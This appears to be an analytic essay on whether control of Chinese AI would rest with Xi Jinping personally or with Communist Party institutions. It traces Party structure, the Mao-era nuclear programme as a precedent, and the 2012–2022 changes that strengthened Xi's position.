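# Who would control Chinese AI: Xi Jinping personally or the institutions of the Communist Party

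## How the Party is organised and what controlling AI would mean

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949. Xi Jinping has led it since November 2012 as general secretary, its highest post. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and has been state president since March 2013.

Artificial intelligence could give China's rulers new means of governing at home and more influence abroad. That power might rest with Xi Jinping personally, or with the committees and commissions through which the Party rules. Outsiders find it hard to tell these apart because Xi heads many of those bodies. Political scientists call a regime personalist when one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or military body can effectively restrain him. They disagree about whether China under Xi meets this definition.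 The Party's meetings are also secret, so outsiders know far more about its rules than about what happens in those meetings.

### From the Congress to the general secretary

Formally, authority in the Party comes from elections. The Party constitution, whose 2022 text China Daily (2023) published in English, provides for a National Congress every five years. The Congress elects the Central Committee, which has about 200 voting members and 170 alternates. The Central Committee meets at least once a year, in sessions called plenums. It elects the Politburo (24 members in 2022), the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven members) and the general secretary, who must already sit on the Standing Committee. It last held these elections on 23 October 2022, with 203 members and 168 alternates attending, according to the communiqué of the CPC Central Committee (2022). The Politburo and its Standing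 Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between plenums, which is nearly all the time.

In practice, the Central Committee members who elect the top leaders also owe their jobs to them. Each member works as a provincial secretary, minister, general or the like, and the top leaders decide who gets those posts. The political scientist Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, calls this relationship "reciprocal accountability". She compares this selectorate, the group with a say in choosing the leader, with the cardinals who elect a pope. However, a cardinal keeps his vote until he turns 80 whatever the pope thinks of him, while a Central Committee member keeps his position only as long as the leadership allows.

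Central Committee members have some power. Provincial officials have held about 45 per cent of the seats since 1997, and Shirk thinks this helps explain why Beijing struggles to carry out policies that hurt provincial finances. But the Central Committee has no committees of its own and met only seven times in the five years before she wrote, so it can slow down a general secretary's policies much more easily than it can overrule him.

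The Party constitution also requires leaders to discuss major issues and vote on them, and the minority must give way. It bans personality cults and forbids any member, "whatever his or her position", to decide a major issue alone. But it also obliges every member to uphold Xi's position as the core of the Party, and no court or legislature can settle a conflict between these duties. Shirk points out that the Party's central apparatus appoints the judges of the highest court and the standing committee of the legislature.

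### The army, the discipline commission and the central commissions

The army answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, and the written rules concentrate power in the commission's chair. The chair "assumes overall responsibility" for the commission's work, whereas the general secretary's listed powers over the Politburo amount to convening its meetings. Different people can hold the two posts. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader of the 1980s, chaired the military commission while other men served as general secretary. Jiang Zemin gave up the Party leadership in 2002 but remained military chair until 2004, so for almost two years the head of the Party did not command its army. The present custom of having one person lead the Party and the army and serve as president dates from the crisis of 1989, when the leadership split over the Tiananmen protests and Deng wanted to strengthen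 Jiang, his new choice as general secretary.

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members. The Party Congress elects the commission, which works under the Central Committee and stations teams inside Party and state organs and state-owned enterprises. Under the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018), the commission shares one organisation with a state body, the National Supervisory Commission, whose remit covers everyone who exercises public power, whether or not they are Party members.

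Removing a member of the Central Committee requires a two-thirds vote of a plenum. But the Politburo can act first and have the plenum confirm the decision later, and in cases of serious crime it decides on expulsion by itself. Whoever controls the Politburo and the investigators can therefore remove members of the body that is supposed to hold the Politburo to account.

Ministries belong to the State Council, the cabinet under the premier. The Party's central commissions rank above them, and each coordinates the ministries in one policy field. Several commissions began as "leading small groups", looser bodies that Chinese leaders had long used to get around bureaucratic obstacles. The 2018 plan turned four of these groups into commissions, for reform, cyberspace, finance and economics, and foreign affairs. It also placed the offices of some new commissions inside the ministries concerned.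 The office of the commission on the rule of law, for example, is in the Ministry of Justice.

Grünberg and Brussee, in *Xi’s Control Room*, a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, call the commissions "political supra-ministries" and trace how the reform commission works:

1. It picks priorities for the year and assigns each to a group of ministries and Party departments.
2. These research and draft the policy, and report back along the way.
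3. The commission approves the final draft at a meeting that Xi chairs. Officials treat the policy as in force from then on, although the State Council often still has to issue it formally.

Between early 2014 and the eve of the 2022 Congress the commission met 66 times and considered 542 documents. Grünberg and Brussee rank it above the State Council but are less sure how much control it gives Xi. More than three quarters of its documents set out long-term plans or broad guidance and leave the details to the agencies. The commission learns about results largely from reports by the people it supervises.

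In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for all such bodies. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), these bodies should concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks and must avoid taking over the functions of others. Xi does not chair every commission. Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member, heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023.

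### Collective leadership before Xi

For about three decades before Xi, the Party tried to keep any one leader from gathering too much power. This effort began with Deng Xiaoping's speech *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng 1980), given in August 1980, four years after Mao Zedong's death. Deng said that Party committees took over all decisions in the name of centralised leadership, and that a few secretaries, above all the first secretary, decided everything within each committee. Leadership by the Party then became leadership by individuals, who could stay for life because there were no rules on retirement or dismissal. Deng did not excuse Mao, but he put more of the blame on institutions, arguing that sound ones restrain bad people and unsound ones can push even good people in the wrong direction.

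Deng's first remedy was to divide posts. Hua Guofeng, then Party chairman, gave up the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, and Deng and several other veterans stepped down as vice-premiers. But Deng rejected a Western separation of powers, so any check on the leader had to come from inside the Party.

Collective leadership grew out of this. Leaders divided the top posts among themselves and settled major matters by consensus in the Standing Committee. The system reached its fullest form under Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012. Each member of the Standing Committee ran a policy field, and Hu was first among equals. The Hoover Institution observed after the 2007 Congress that the Politburo also balanced the main institutions against each other, a technique Deng had used.

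According to Shirk, under collective leadership each bureaucracy acquired a patron on the Standing Committee, members avoided questioning one another's business because they feared an open split, and corruption spread. She thinks these failures help explain why so many in the elite accepted a stronger leader in 2012.

Limits on time in office were introduced piecemeal. The 1982 state constitution limited the president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms but set no limit for the military chair. Under the Party's own constitution of that year, leading officials merely had no right to lifelong tenure. A 2006 Party regulation limited officials to two consecutive five-year terms in the same post, according to China Daily's *CPC regulations target nepotism in govt* (2006). The China scholar Miller, in *The Problem of Hu Jintao's Successor*, doubted that this applied to the top leaders.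 The regulation covered the "work departments and organs" of the Central Committee, and the Politburo, which appoints the heads of those departments, does not seem to be one of them.

The retirement age for top leaders dates from 1997, when the leadership decided that Politburo members aged 70 or over should retire, though Jiang stayed on at 71. Shirk interprets the rule as a way to remove a rival, Qiao Shi, and the lowering of the age to 68 in 2002 as a way to remove another, Li Ruihuan. By the 2010s the rule was known as "seven up, eight down", meaning that leaders could stay on at 67 but had to leave at 68. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, notes that no rule book contains it. In 2006, Miller still thought that a Standing Committee member who would be 68 at the next Congress need not retire, which suggests that even close observers could be sure of little.

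Arranged successions were a major achievement of the system. Hu joined the Standing Committee in 1992, became vice president in 1998 and a vice chairman of the military commission in 1999, and took over the Party in 2002. Miller calls this the first orderly, planned succession of leaders in a major communist country. Xi's preparation was shorter. He joined the Standing Committee in 2007 and took charge of the Party's daily administration, which let him build relationships up and down the hierarchy, as Miller pointed out at the time in *Xi Jinping and the Party Apparatus*. Many believe he beat Li Keqiang in a straw poll of the Central Committee that year, but the Party never published the result.

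The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, says observers took the handovers of 2002 and 2012 as proof that limits on personal power were becoming permanent. Two handovers are weak evidence for that. Deng had apparently picked Hu, who took over in 2002, so only the 2012 handover tested whether the Party could choose a leader without a founding figure deciding for it.

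| Practice before 2012 | Status | Reach or weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive terms for president and premier | Written, state constitution | Left out the military chair and all Party posts |
| Two terms in the same post | Written, Party regulation of 2006 | Probably left out the Politburo and the general secretary |
| Retirement ages for lower and middle ranks | Written | Left out top Party leaders |
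| Collective leadership as a principle | Written, Party constitution | No enforcement from outside the Party |
| A policy field for each Standing Committee member | Habit | A new leader could rearrange it |
| Retirement from the Politburo at 70, later 68 | Habit | Jiang exempted himself in 1997 |
| Two terms as general secretary | Habit | Jiang served 13 years; only Hu served exactly two terms |
| A successor on the Standing Committee years in advance | Habit | Depended on the incumbent's cooperation |

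The written limits mostly applied to people below the top leader, who was himself constrained mostly by convention. Written limits could also be removed. The legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and *Promotion and Demotion in China* (Pieke, Zhou and Shan, 2022) found that new rules for officials omitted the retirement ages and term limits in the 2015 version.

### Four powers over AI

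China has a lot of AI to control. As of December 2026, Chinese developers, most of them private firms, make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models remain some months behind the strongest American systems. The Record reported in November 2026 (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*) that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

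"Control" of such systems can mean at least four different powers:

- Setting goals: deciding what AI is for, what it must not do and which uses come first.
- Directing developers: telling the firms and laboratories what to build, and giving or withholding money, chips and permission.
- Operating systems: running them from day to day, writing their instructions and seeing what they produce.
- Removing people: dismissing or arresting anyone who does one of these things.

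The Party's formal hold on developers depends on who owns them. Any enterprise with three or more Party members must have a Party organisation. In a state-owned company, that organisation's leading body discusses and decides major issues. In a private one, the organisation implements Party policy and oversees compliance with the law, a much weaker role than directing the engineers' work. Orders to a private AI firm therefore have to come mainly from regulators, central commissions or the leaders themselves.

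Suppose the leadership wants a system that searches bank, property and travel records for signs of corruption among officials. The Standing Committee decides which ranks it should cover. A ministry hires a private company and supervises the work. Staff of the discipline commission run the searches and choose which results to investigate. The Politburo can have any of these people dismissed. The general secretary may dominate the decisions about whom to search and whom to dismiss, yet never see the raw results. An investigator who leaves a friend's name off the list has used the system against the general secretary, who can punish the investigator only if someone reports the omission and someone else is able to do the job.

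Xi would control this system personally if he could add or remove a name on his order alone and nobody on the Standing Committee or in the discipline commission could refuse. The Party's institutions would control it if one of those bodies could refuse him without its members losing their jobs within a year.

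## Who controlled China's nuclear and missile programmes under Mao

The Party has controlled a decisive new technology before. Between 1955 and 1967, China went from having very few nuclear physicists to exploding a hydrogen bomb, despite a famine and a break with its main ally. Mao Zedong led the Party and its Central Military Commission throughout. Zhou Enlai, the premier, managed the programme, and Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of military research, ran much of the scientific work.

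Mao decided whether to build the weapons and roughly when to test them. Zhou and Nie made most of the other decisions, and the army had little say in what the weapons were for. This account rests mainly on documents and histories that the Chinese authorities chose to publish. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) points out that the original archives remain closed even to trusted researchers in China's own weapons laboratories. The published record therefore probably understates quarrels among the leaders.

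### The decision of 1955 and the loss of Soviet help

On 15 January 1955 an enlarged meeting of the Central Secretariat, then the Party's innermost leadership, decided to develop atomic energy. *Tackling Crucial Scientific and Technical Research Tasks* (Chen 2025) treats this as the decision to build a bomb as well. Mao and his colleagues had been thinking about nuclear weapons since the bombing of Hiroshima almost ten years earlier, according to *The Origins of Chinese Nuclear Strategic Thought* (Niu 2024).

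Most ministers were in no position to object to the plans, because they learned of them afterwards, perhaps only in part, and knew too little about atomic energy. On 31 January 1955 Zhou told the State Council that the Soviet Union would help China with atomic energy. He said the leaders had discussed this many times but had wanted to firm it up before reporting it. The published excerpt of his speech (Zhou 1955, *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*) does not mention a decision to build a bomb. Zhou admitted that after several briefings from scientists, he and his colleagues could do little more than recognise the terms in the documents. When he asked the education minister whether he understood atomic energy, the minister said no, and Zhou told him to attend some lectures.

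In July the leadership put Chen Yun, Bo Yibo and Nie in charge. A new ministry followed in 1956 to run the nuclear industry. From 1958 it had a deliberately dull name, the Second Ministry of Machine Building.

The Soviet Union was the only outside party that could seriously obstruct the programme. It had agreed to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron and was training Chinese scientists. In June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended support for the weapons work. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) attributes this to alarm at Mao, who had talked of accepting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. If Zhao is right, Mao's personal views led to the loss of the programme's main supplier. In July Zhou passed on the leadership's decision to start from scratch and allow eight years to build a bomb. The project was code-named 596, after the year and month in which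 the Soviet Union ended its support.

### The famine and the Central Special Committee

By 1961 the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise rapidly, had led to a famine in which at least 30 million people died. Zhao writes that many government officials opposed spending more on the bomb. The dispute reached its height that summer at a defence industry conference in Beidaihe, where Nie argued for continuing the bomb programme.

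The programme went on, and other ministries had to supply it. On 16 July 1961 the Party leadership ordered them to hand over staff and facilities, in a document the Wilson Center has published as *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision with respect to Several Issues* (1961). The nuclear ministry was to receive 86 senior scientists and engineers, as well as 92 managers and officials, who were due by October. The coal ministry had to give up an experienced team of shaft-sinkers, the health ministry about 50 doctors and medical researchers, and the trade unions a large sanatorium. The order was issued in the Central Committee's name and does not record who had argued for what, but it shows that ministries could not keep their staff even when they had urgent needs of their own. Mao, or the other top leaders acting together, could have stopped the programme in 1961, but the officials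 who had to give up staff and facilities for it could not.

Chen reports that the leaders also stopped or cut back research on nuclear power stations, medicine and farming to free money and scientists for the bomb.

In 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years. Mao approved the plan and added an instruction that everyone should cooperate to get it done. The Politburo then created the Central Special Committee, with 15 members:

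- Zhou Enlai, the premier, in the chair
- seven vice-premiers: He Long, Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian, Bo Yibo, Lu Dingyi, Nie Rongzhen and Luo Ruiqing
- seven men of ministerial rank: Zhao Erlu, Zhang Aiping, Wang Heshou, Liu Jie, Sun Zhiyuan, Duan Junyi and Gao Yang

The committee could move people, materials and money as it saw fit, and it checked whether agencies were keeping to the plan. This worked because its members ran the agencies involved. Li Fuchun ran state planning, Li Xiannian the finance ministry, Wang the metallurgy ministry and Liu the nuclear ministry, while Luo was chief of the general staff. If the bomb designers needed a special alloy, the minister whose factories could make it was on the committee, as were the men who controlled his budget and production targets, and his own boss chaired it. Ordinarily, the same request might have passed through several ministries that had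 no reason to hurry.

Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes the bureaucracy of the time as deeply fragmented. He thinks the threat of war made mobilisation easier to justify. At its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, the committee gave the atomic bomb priority over other advanced weapons.

Nie was the link between this committee and the laboratories. In 1961 he told the missile academy, the nuclear ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to work together, and the Academy of Sciences eventually put more than 30 institutes to work on over 300 projects. But he did not have final authority over matters outside research. According to the record held by the Wilson Center (1957), he drafted a letter in July 1957 about delaying a technical agreement with the Soviet Union and sent it to Zhou. Zhou passed it to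 Mao and three other leaders and recommended that they approve it.

### Who chose the test dates

The preparations for the first test show what Mao decided himself and what he left to others. From April 1964 General Zhang Aiping ran the test site and reported directly to Zhou over a special telephone line, according to *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from political scientist M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019). In September the Special Committee debated the date without settling it. Zhou then gave Mao three options in his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (Zhou 1964): test between mid-October and early November, wait until April or May and combine it with an air-dropped test, or postpone it until new bases and missile production were ready. He asked for a meeting within three days because preparations would take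 at least twenty days.

Mao wanted the bomb sooner, "since it will scare people". He chose among dates that Zhou's committee had worked out, and he depended on its members to tell him what was feasible. Zhou waited for Mao's decision before going ahead.

Zhou allowed only eight people to know the date of the test. In a second *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (Zhou 1964), on 11 October, he proposed that the commanders at the site, rather than these eight, choose a time between 15 and 20 October according to the weather. They exploded the device on 16 October. The designers did not fully trust the detonating equipment, so they had added a manual stop button. An engineer, Hui Zhongxi, had the job of watching the voltage in the last seconds and pressing the button if the reading was wrong. Yu, who helped to build the bomb, recalls in *China's Initiation of the Nuclear Weapon Project*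 (Yu 2009) that more nervous colleagues had not dared to take the post.

A week after China's second test, an air drop on 14 May 1965, Zhou described the same division of labour to military planners. He said that Mao had decided to go ahead although he expected foreign condemnation, the Special Committee had set the date, and the commanders at the site had handled the details (*Zhou Enlai's Speech at the War-Planning Meeting of the Central Military Commission*, 1965). Mao still checked the public announcement. Zhou sent him the draft after the other members of the Standing Committee had read it, and asked for a reply by telephone (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Test*, Zhou 1965).

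### Keeping nuclear strategy from the army

Soldiers built the test site and later manned the missiles, but Party leaders decided the weapons' purpose. Fravel distinguishes nuclear policy, which sets that purpose and the conditions for using the weapons, from nuclear strategy, the military's plans for carrying out the policy. Zhou began drafting the policy five days before the first test. He consulted the foreign ministry, the Special Committee and the general staff, but his drafting team was the editor of the *People's Daily*, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy head of propaganda. The text then went to Mao and five other leaders for approval.

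China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, so the army could plan only for retaliation. Its missiles had to survive an attack before it could fire them, and it put most of them in tunnels and silos. The promise outlasted the leaders who made it. Fravel counts eighteen references to it in the missile force's 1996 strategy manual.

The leaders kept direct command of the missiles too. Regulations issued in 1967 put the missile force's development, deployment, movements and operations under the Central Military Commission. Chinese leaders have put strict control ahead of the force's survival when the two have conflicted, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. The commission formally held this authority, but Mao chaired it, and nobody else on it could have given the missile force an order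 against his wishes.

This kind of control weakened China militarily. For more than three decades after 1964, China lacked the forces and doctrine to protect itself from a disarming first strike. Fravel and Medeiros attribute this partly to the leaders' beliefs and partly to organisational and political obstacles to new doctrine. Lewis and Xue (2012) found in *Making China's Nuclear War Plan* that Mao's revolutionary thinking dominated the missile force for the last ten years of his rule, and that China developed its first real nuclear strategy only in the mid-1980s.

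The choice of weapons also depended on who was in charge. Under Mao, planners thought China needed tactical warheads to counter a Soviet invasion. Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials stopped work on two types of these warheads and later chose not to deploy a neutron bomb that Chinese scientists had developed. The Party still had a Politburo and a military commission, much as before, but its leader had different priorities.

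### What the Cultural Revolution did to the programme

In 1966 Mao started the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against much of the Party's leadership in which student Red Guards and rival factions attacked people in authority. On 27 October that year, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas of its own territory. Some Western writers have said that Red Guards launched it, perhaps without permission.

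Kulacki finds a different account in the Chinese histories. The Central Military Commission heard from the technical institutions early in 1966, and a meeting chaired by Zhou decided on the flight on 11 March, before the Cultural Revolution began. Mao and Zhou authorised it and Nie supervised it. Zhou told the meeting that the worst outcome would be a crime against the Chinese people. Yu credits the decision to the Special Committee and recalls that the authorities moved more than 10,000 residents out of the missile's path. The leaders could have cancelled the flight and kept testing with aircraft, but they wanted a weapon that would reach its target, and American or Soviet fighters could easily have intercepted the bombers.

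Red Guards did not order the launch, and their disruption threatened it. They were seizing trains across the country, and managers at the warhead plant in Qinghai begged Zhou to keep them off the train that would carry the warheads. Nie asked Zhou to ban wall posters, mass protests and public denunciation sessions throughout the nuclear complex. Staff at the launch site were ordered not to discuss the politics of the Cultural Revolution.

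The hydrogen bomb stayed on schedule through the same period. Soon after the first test in 1964, Zhou had passed on a plan from "the centre" (the top leadership) for an air drop in 1965, a nuclear missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Mao urged speed but could not choose a design. A group under the physicist Yu Min took its calculations to a computing institute in Shanghai, and the scientists settled on one approach after more than a year's work. They tested it at reduced power on 28 December 1966. They tested the full bomb on 17 June 1967, after engineers had made a parachute that gave the bomber time to get away.

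Zhou's protection either did not last or did not reach far enough. According to Zhao, between 1969 and 1971 campaigners persecuted about 80 per cent of the managers in the nuclear research and manufacturing facilities and about 90 per cent of the senior and middle-ranking scientists and technicians. They killed Wu Jilin, the director of the base. A few years earlier, Wu had found a maker for the bomb's special detonators by writing to a former student who was chief engineer at a munitions factory.

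In the missile ministry, two factions named 915 and 916 fought for control. In June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in rocket materials. Zhou then had officials draw up a list of scientists to protect. His need for a list suggests that a post in the country's most favoured programme gave little protection by itself.

In the published accounts, Zhou Enlai and Nie Rongzhen shielded the nuclear programme, and they could do so because Mao wanted the bomb and kept them in office. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, instead credits the Central Committee and the army with protecting the programme from Mao's intervention. This gives the institutions too much credit, since the Central Committee held no plenum between August 1966 and October 1968.

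Zhou's letter of 11 October 1964 went to Mao and seven other leaders. By the time of the hydrogen bomb test, Mao had turned on five of the seven: Liu Shaoqi (the head of state), Deng Xiaoping, Peng Zhen, He Long and Luo Ruiqing. The Special Committee could delay Mao by telling him that something was not ready, but it is hard to see how it could have refused him. The test in the previous section was whether members of an institution could say no and still have their jobs a year later. By that test, the programme was under Mao's personal control by 1967 at the latest. The evidence for 1955 to 1962 is less clear, because Mao and his colleagues mostly seem to have wanted the same thing.

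### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cheung argues that China has returned to something like the Mao-era model. He says the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 brought the leadership of Chinese science "almost full circle back to its Cold War origins", with a centralised, Party-led body working in a hostile world. He adds that the new commission is much more than a modern Special Committee, because the system it oversees is far larger, more commercial and more closely tied to other countries.

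Those differences matter a good deal for control. In 1961 the leadership could move a team of miners from one ministry to another because the state employed all of them. Today the leadership can pressure or punish the private firms behind most Chinese AI, but their engineers can resign, and the firms need customers and investors as well as official approval.

Mao's programme also had very few users. The warheads sat at a small number of guarded sites, and the missile force could not fire them without an order from the top leadership. A country that restricted AI this tightly would not get much economic benefit from it. Millions of people use Chinese models, some of them on their own machines, for purposes that no commission has approved. Cheung notes that the Mao-era system was good at original research but produced few weapons. A few bombs were enough to frighten an enemy, but AI has to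 spread through factories, offices and the army before it changes the balance of power much.

Bombs were also easier than AI for a leader without technical knowledge to check. Mao did not need to understand physics to learn whether a test had worked, since Zhang could report the explosion to Zhou by telephone. A leader who uses AI to search for corrupt officials, as in the earlier example, has no such simple check, because he cannot tell from the results whether a name is missing.

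The precedent would fit much better if the leadership moved the most capable models into a closed state project. Such a project would need scarce chips, a few large data centres and a small group of cleared engineers. A committee of ministers could assign these much as Zhou's committee did. The general secretary could then decide what to build and when to use it, as Mao did. He would also need someone like Zhou to run the project, and would have to rely on that person to tell him what the system could do.

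## How the rules on the top leader changed, 2012 to 2022

When Xi Jinping took over the Party in November 2012, he had one vote among seven on the Standing Committee, and most observers expected him to retire after ten years. At the end of 2022 he still had one vote among seven, but he had begun a third term, his colleagues had to report to him in writing every year, and Party regulations named him and required investigators and police to defend his position.

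The Party published most of the decisions that made these changes. Few of them gave Xi new formal powers. They mostly removed reasons for him to leave and made it riskier for others to oppose him.

### Xi's commissions

Xi first built up the bodies he chaired himself. In November 2013, a year after becoming leader, he set up a National Security Commission. Jiang Zemin had tried to create a similar body in 1997, modelled on the American National Security Council, but his colleagues objected and he had to settle for a leading small group, according to Kou (2024), in *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping's rule*. By March 2014 Xi also headed new groups for reform, cyberspace and army reorganisation. Kou counts ten major groups under Xi, seven of them new.

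Much of the groups' work had belonged to the premier. Under Jiang and Hu Jintao, the premier made day-to-day decisions on the economy and the general secretary had the final say. After 2012, Xi and his premier, Li Keqiang, offered different directions for economic policy, and it became unclear who was in charge. Four groups became commissions in March 2018, which settled much of the question in Xi's favour because commissions could issue documents and orders to government agencies.

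For years, no published Party rule gave the general secretary authority over the central commissions. The Central Committee adopted such a rule in September 2020, in a regulation on its own work. Li (2020), in *Mapping the power of the Party Centre*, found that most of the general secretary's powers in this regulation dated back to the 1982 Party constitution, but that the power to direct the commissions was new. The commissions submit their decisions to the Standing Committee only "if necessary". Because the general secretary also sets the Standing Committee's agenda, he has a large say in which of those decisions it considers.

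Official media began to promote the army's "chairman responsibility system" in October 2014, and a reorganisation in January 2016 put 15 new departments directly under the Central Military Commission. An officer told Shirk that generals had administered the army under Hu, but that Xi ran it himself.

Kou expected Xi to head the Central Science and Technology Commission too, but that post went to Ding Xuexiang, who had long been Xi's aide.

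### The "core" title of 2016

On 27 October 2016, a plenum called on all Party members to unite around the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping as the core" (China Daily, *Party ramps up supervision*, 2016). Deng Xiaoping had given the title of "core" to Jiang Zemin, but Hu Jintao never received it.

The title marks Xi as the Party's final authority, but no published rule lists what a core leader may do. In 1943 the Politburo gave Mao Zedong a written right to make the final decision on questions before the Secretariat, then a body of three men, but no comparable grant to Xi is publicly known.

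The same plenum adopted norms on political life within the Party, which rank just below the Party constitution and were drafted by a group Xi headed. The norms call a leadership core vital to any country or party, but also forbid any organisation or person to violate collective leadership for any reason. A Party secretary must treat himself as an equal member of his committee during discussions and must not behave like a patriarch. Members may not congratulate leaders on their birthdays. In his explanation to the plenum, Xi confirmed that the 1980 rules on collective leadership and against arbitrary decisions by individuals still applied.

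These provisions would restrain Xi if anyone could enforce them. An official whose superior demands blind obedience may complain to a higher Party organisation, up to the central leadership. A Standing Committee member with the same complaint about Xi would have to take it to the Politburo, which only Xi can convene, or to the Central Committee, which the Politburo convenes.

The Central Committee's 2021 opinion on supervising "first-in-command" officials has the same gap. It quotes Xi's view that supervision from above works best for the top official at each level, and it makes each chief responsible for supervising the chiefs one level down, but Xi has no chief above him.

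### The 2017 congress and the annual reports to Xi

The congress of October 2017 added "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" to the list of guides to action in the Party constitution. Xi became the third leader named in the official ideology, and the first since Mao to be named while in power. The amendment gave him no vote or veto, but it meant that a colleague who rejected his main ideas would be departing from doctrine that Party members must follow. Because the doctrine is his, Xi can also interpret it with more authority than anyone else.

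In other respects the congress was fairly conventional. Shirk notes that it kept to the retirement age of 68, even though this meant that Xi's close ally Wang Qishan, the head of the discipline commission, had to step down. The new Standing Committee consisted of the most senior Politburo members and included men linked to Jiang and Hu. *Party Congress raises Xi's prestige and power* (2017), a forecast published the day after the congress, argued that these men did not owe their careers to Xi and would be able to restrain him.

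The method of choosing leaders changed more than the result. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held straw polls on candidates for the top posts. In 2017 Xi instead held 57 interviews with senior officials, while other leaders interviewed ministers and generals. Xinhua defended the change by saying that canvassing and bribery had spoiled the polls. That may be true, but a secret poll let an official oppose the leader's candidate without the leader knowing, which is difficult in an interview with him.

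On 27 October, three days after the congress closed, the new Politburo agreed on a regulation about its own members. According to Xinhua's *Senior officials urged to uphold leadership of CPC Central Committee* (2017), they must "firmly safeguard" Xi's position as the core, report major issues to the Central Committee, and submit a written report on their work to the Central Committee and Xi every year.

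The members submitted the first reports in March 2018. The Indian research centre CCAS, summarising Xinhua, says the reports covered seven topics, beginning with how the members had defended the central leadership with Xi as its core. Kou says Xi read the reports and replied with comments and requirements. Hu had been first among equals, and a leader in that position does not normally review annual self-assessments from the others.

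### Why the presidency mattered less than it seemed

On 11 March 2018 the legislature amended the state constitution, deleting a clause from Article 79 under which the president and vice president "must not serve more than two consecutive terms". According to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018), 2,958 delegates voted in favour, two voted against and three abstained.

Removing the presidential term limit in 2018 changed little legally, although many news reports treated it as the act that allowed Xi to rule for life. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, and the two posts that carry power, general secretary and chair of the military commission, never had term limits. Lin (2019), in *The 2018 Constitutional Amendments*, traces the lack of a limit on the commission chair to Deng. The drafters of the 1982 constitution wrote a longer chapter on the commission, but Deng cut it to two articles,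 neither of which limits the chair's time in office. Under the old Article 79, Xi could have handed the presidency to someone else in 2023 and kept leading the Party and the army.

Defenders of the amendment used this to justify it. Shiu Sin Por, a former head of the Hong Kong government's policy unit, argued that it merely put all three posts on the same footing. But the Party could also have done that by limiting the other two. Hu's advisers had hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the Party constitution, but he never did. The drafters of the 2018 amendment were not against term limits in general. They left the premier's limit in place and limited the head of the new State Supervision Commission, the anti-corruption body, to two consecutive terms.

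Lin concludes that the change had almost no practical effect but sent a very bad signal. It indicated that Xi intended to stay and that ambitious officials would be unwise to wait for him to retire.

The amendment also made resistance harder to organise. Officials who want a leader to go might each act if enough others did, but none can safely ask the others. With a written term limit, they all know when he is due to leave and can all see if he stays on. Anyone who objects at that point is only asking him to obey the constitution. Without the limit, an official who thinks Xi has served too long has to present this as his own opinion, even though he has a duty to defend Xi's position.

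The old term limit covered only the presidency, the least powerful of the three posts, and there is no evidence that anyone in the elite planned to use it against Xi. But the leadership cared enough about the change to suppress discussion of it. In September 2017, before the party congress, it decided to amend the constitution, but the public learned of the plan only weeks before the vote. Censors then removed phrases such as "I disagree" and "Xi Zedong", as The New Daily reported in *China abolishes presidential term limits, allowing Xi Jinping to rule indefinitely* (2018).

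### The Two Establishments and the 2022 congress

The duty to defend Xi then spread to the organisations that could arrest people. A 2019 regulation on political and legal work applied it to the courts, prosecutors, police and state security. A December 2021 regulation on the discipline commissions made it their "highest political principle". In the earlier example of discipline inspectors using AI to search officials' records, the staff who choose which results to pursue would have this duty.

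In November 2021 a plenum adopted a resolution on the Party's history, the third of its kind. The first, in 1945, cemented Mao's leadership, and the second, in 1981, criticised him for acting arbitrarily and placing himself above the Central Committee. The 2021 resolution declared that the Party had established Xi as the core of the Central Committee and of the whole Party, and had established the guiding role of his thought. Officials call these the Two Establishments and have repeated the phrase constantly since.

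The resolution created no office or procedure, but it has disciplinary force because the 2016 norms forbid members to contradict the central leadership's decisions in public. A member who argued openly that the Party needed no core, or a different one, would break that rule. The 2022 congress wrote a duty to uphold Xi's core position into the Party constitution but left out the "Two Establishments" formula.

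That congress had a far greater effect on who held power. On 23 October 2022 the new Central Committee elected Xi to a third term as general secretary. According to Kou, all four newcomers to the Standing Committee (Li Qiang, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi) had strong connections with him. The 2017 forecast had relied on colleagues who owed Xi nothing, and most of them were now gone.

The leadership broke the custom of "seven up, eight down" in both directions, though none of its decisions broke a written rule. Li Keqiang and another Standing Committee member, Wang Yang, retired at 67, although the custom allowed them to stay. Xi stayed at 69, and General Zhang Youxia kept his Politburo seat at 72. Hu Chunhua, previously the youngest member of the Politburo, lost his seat.

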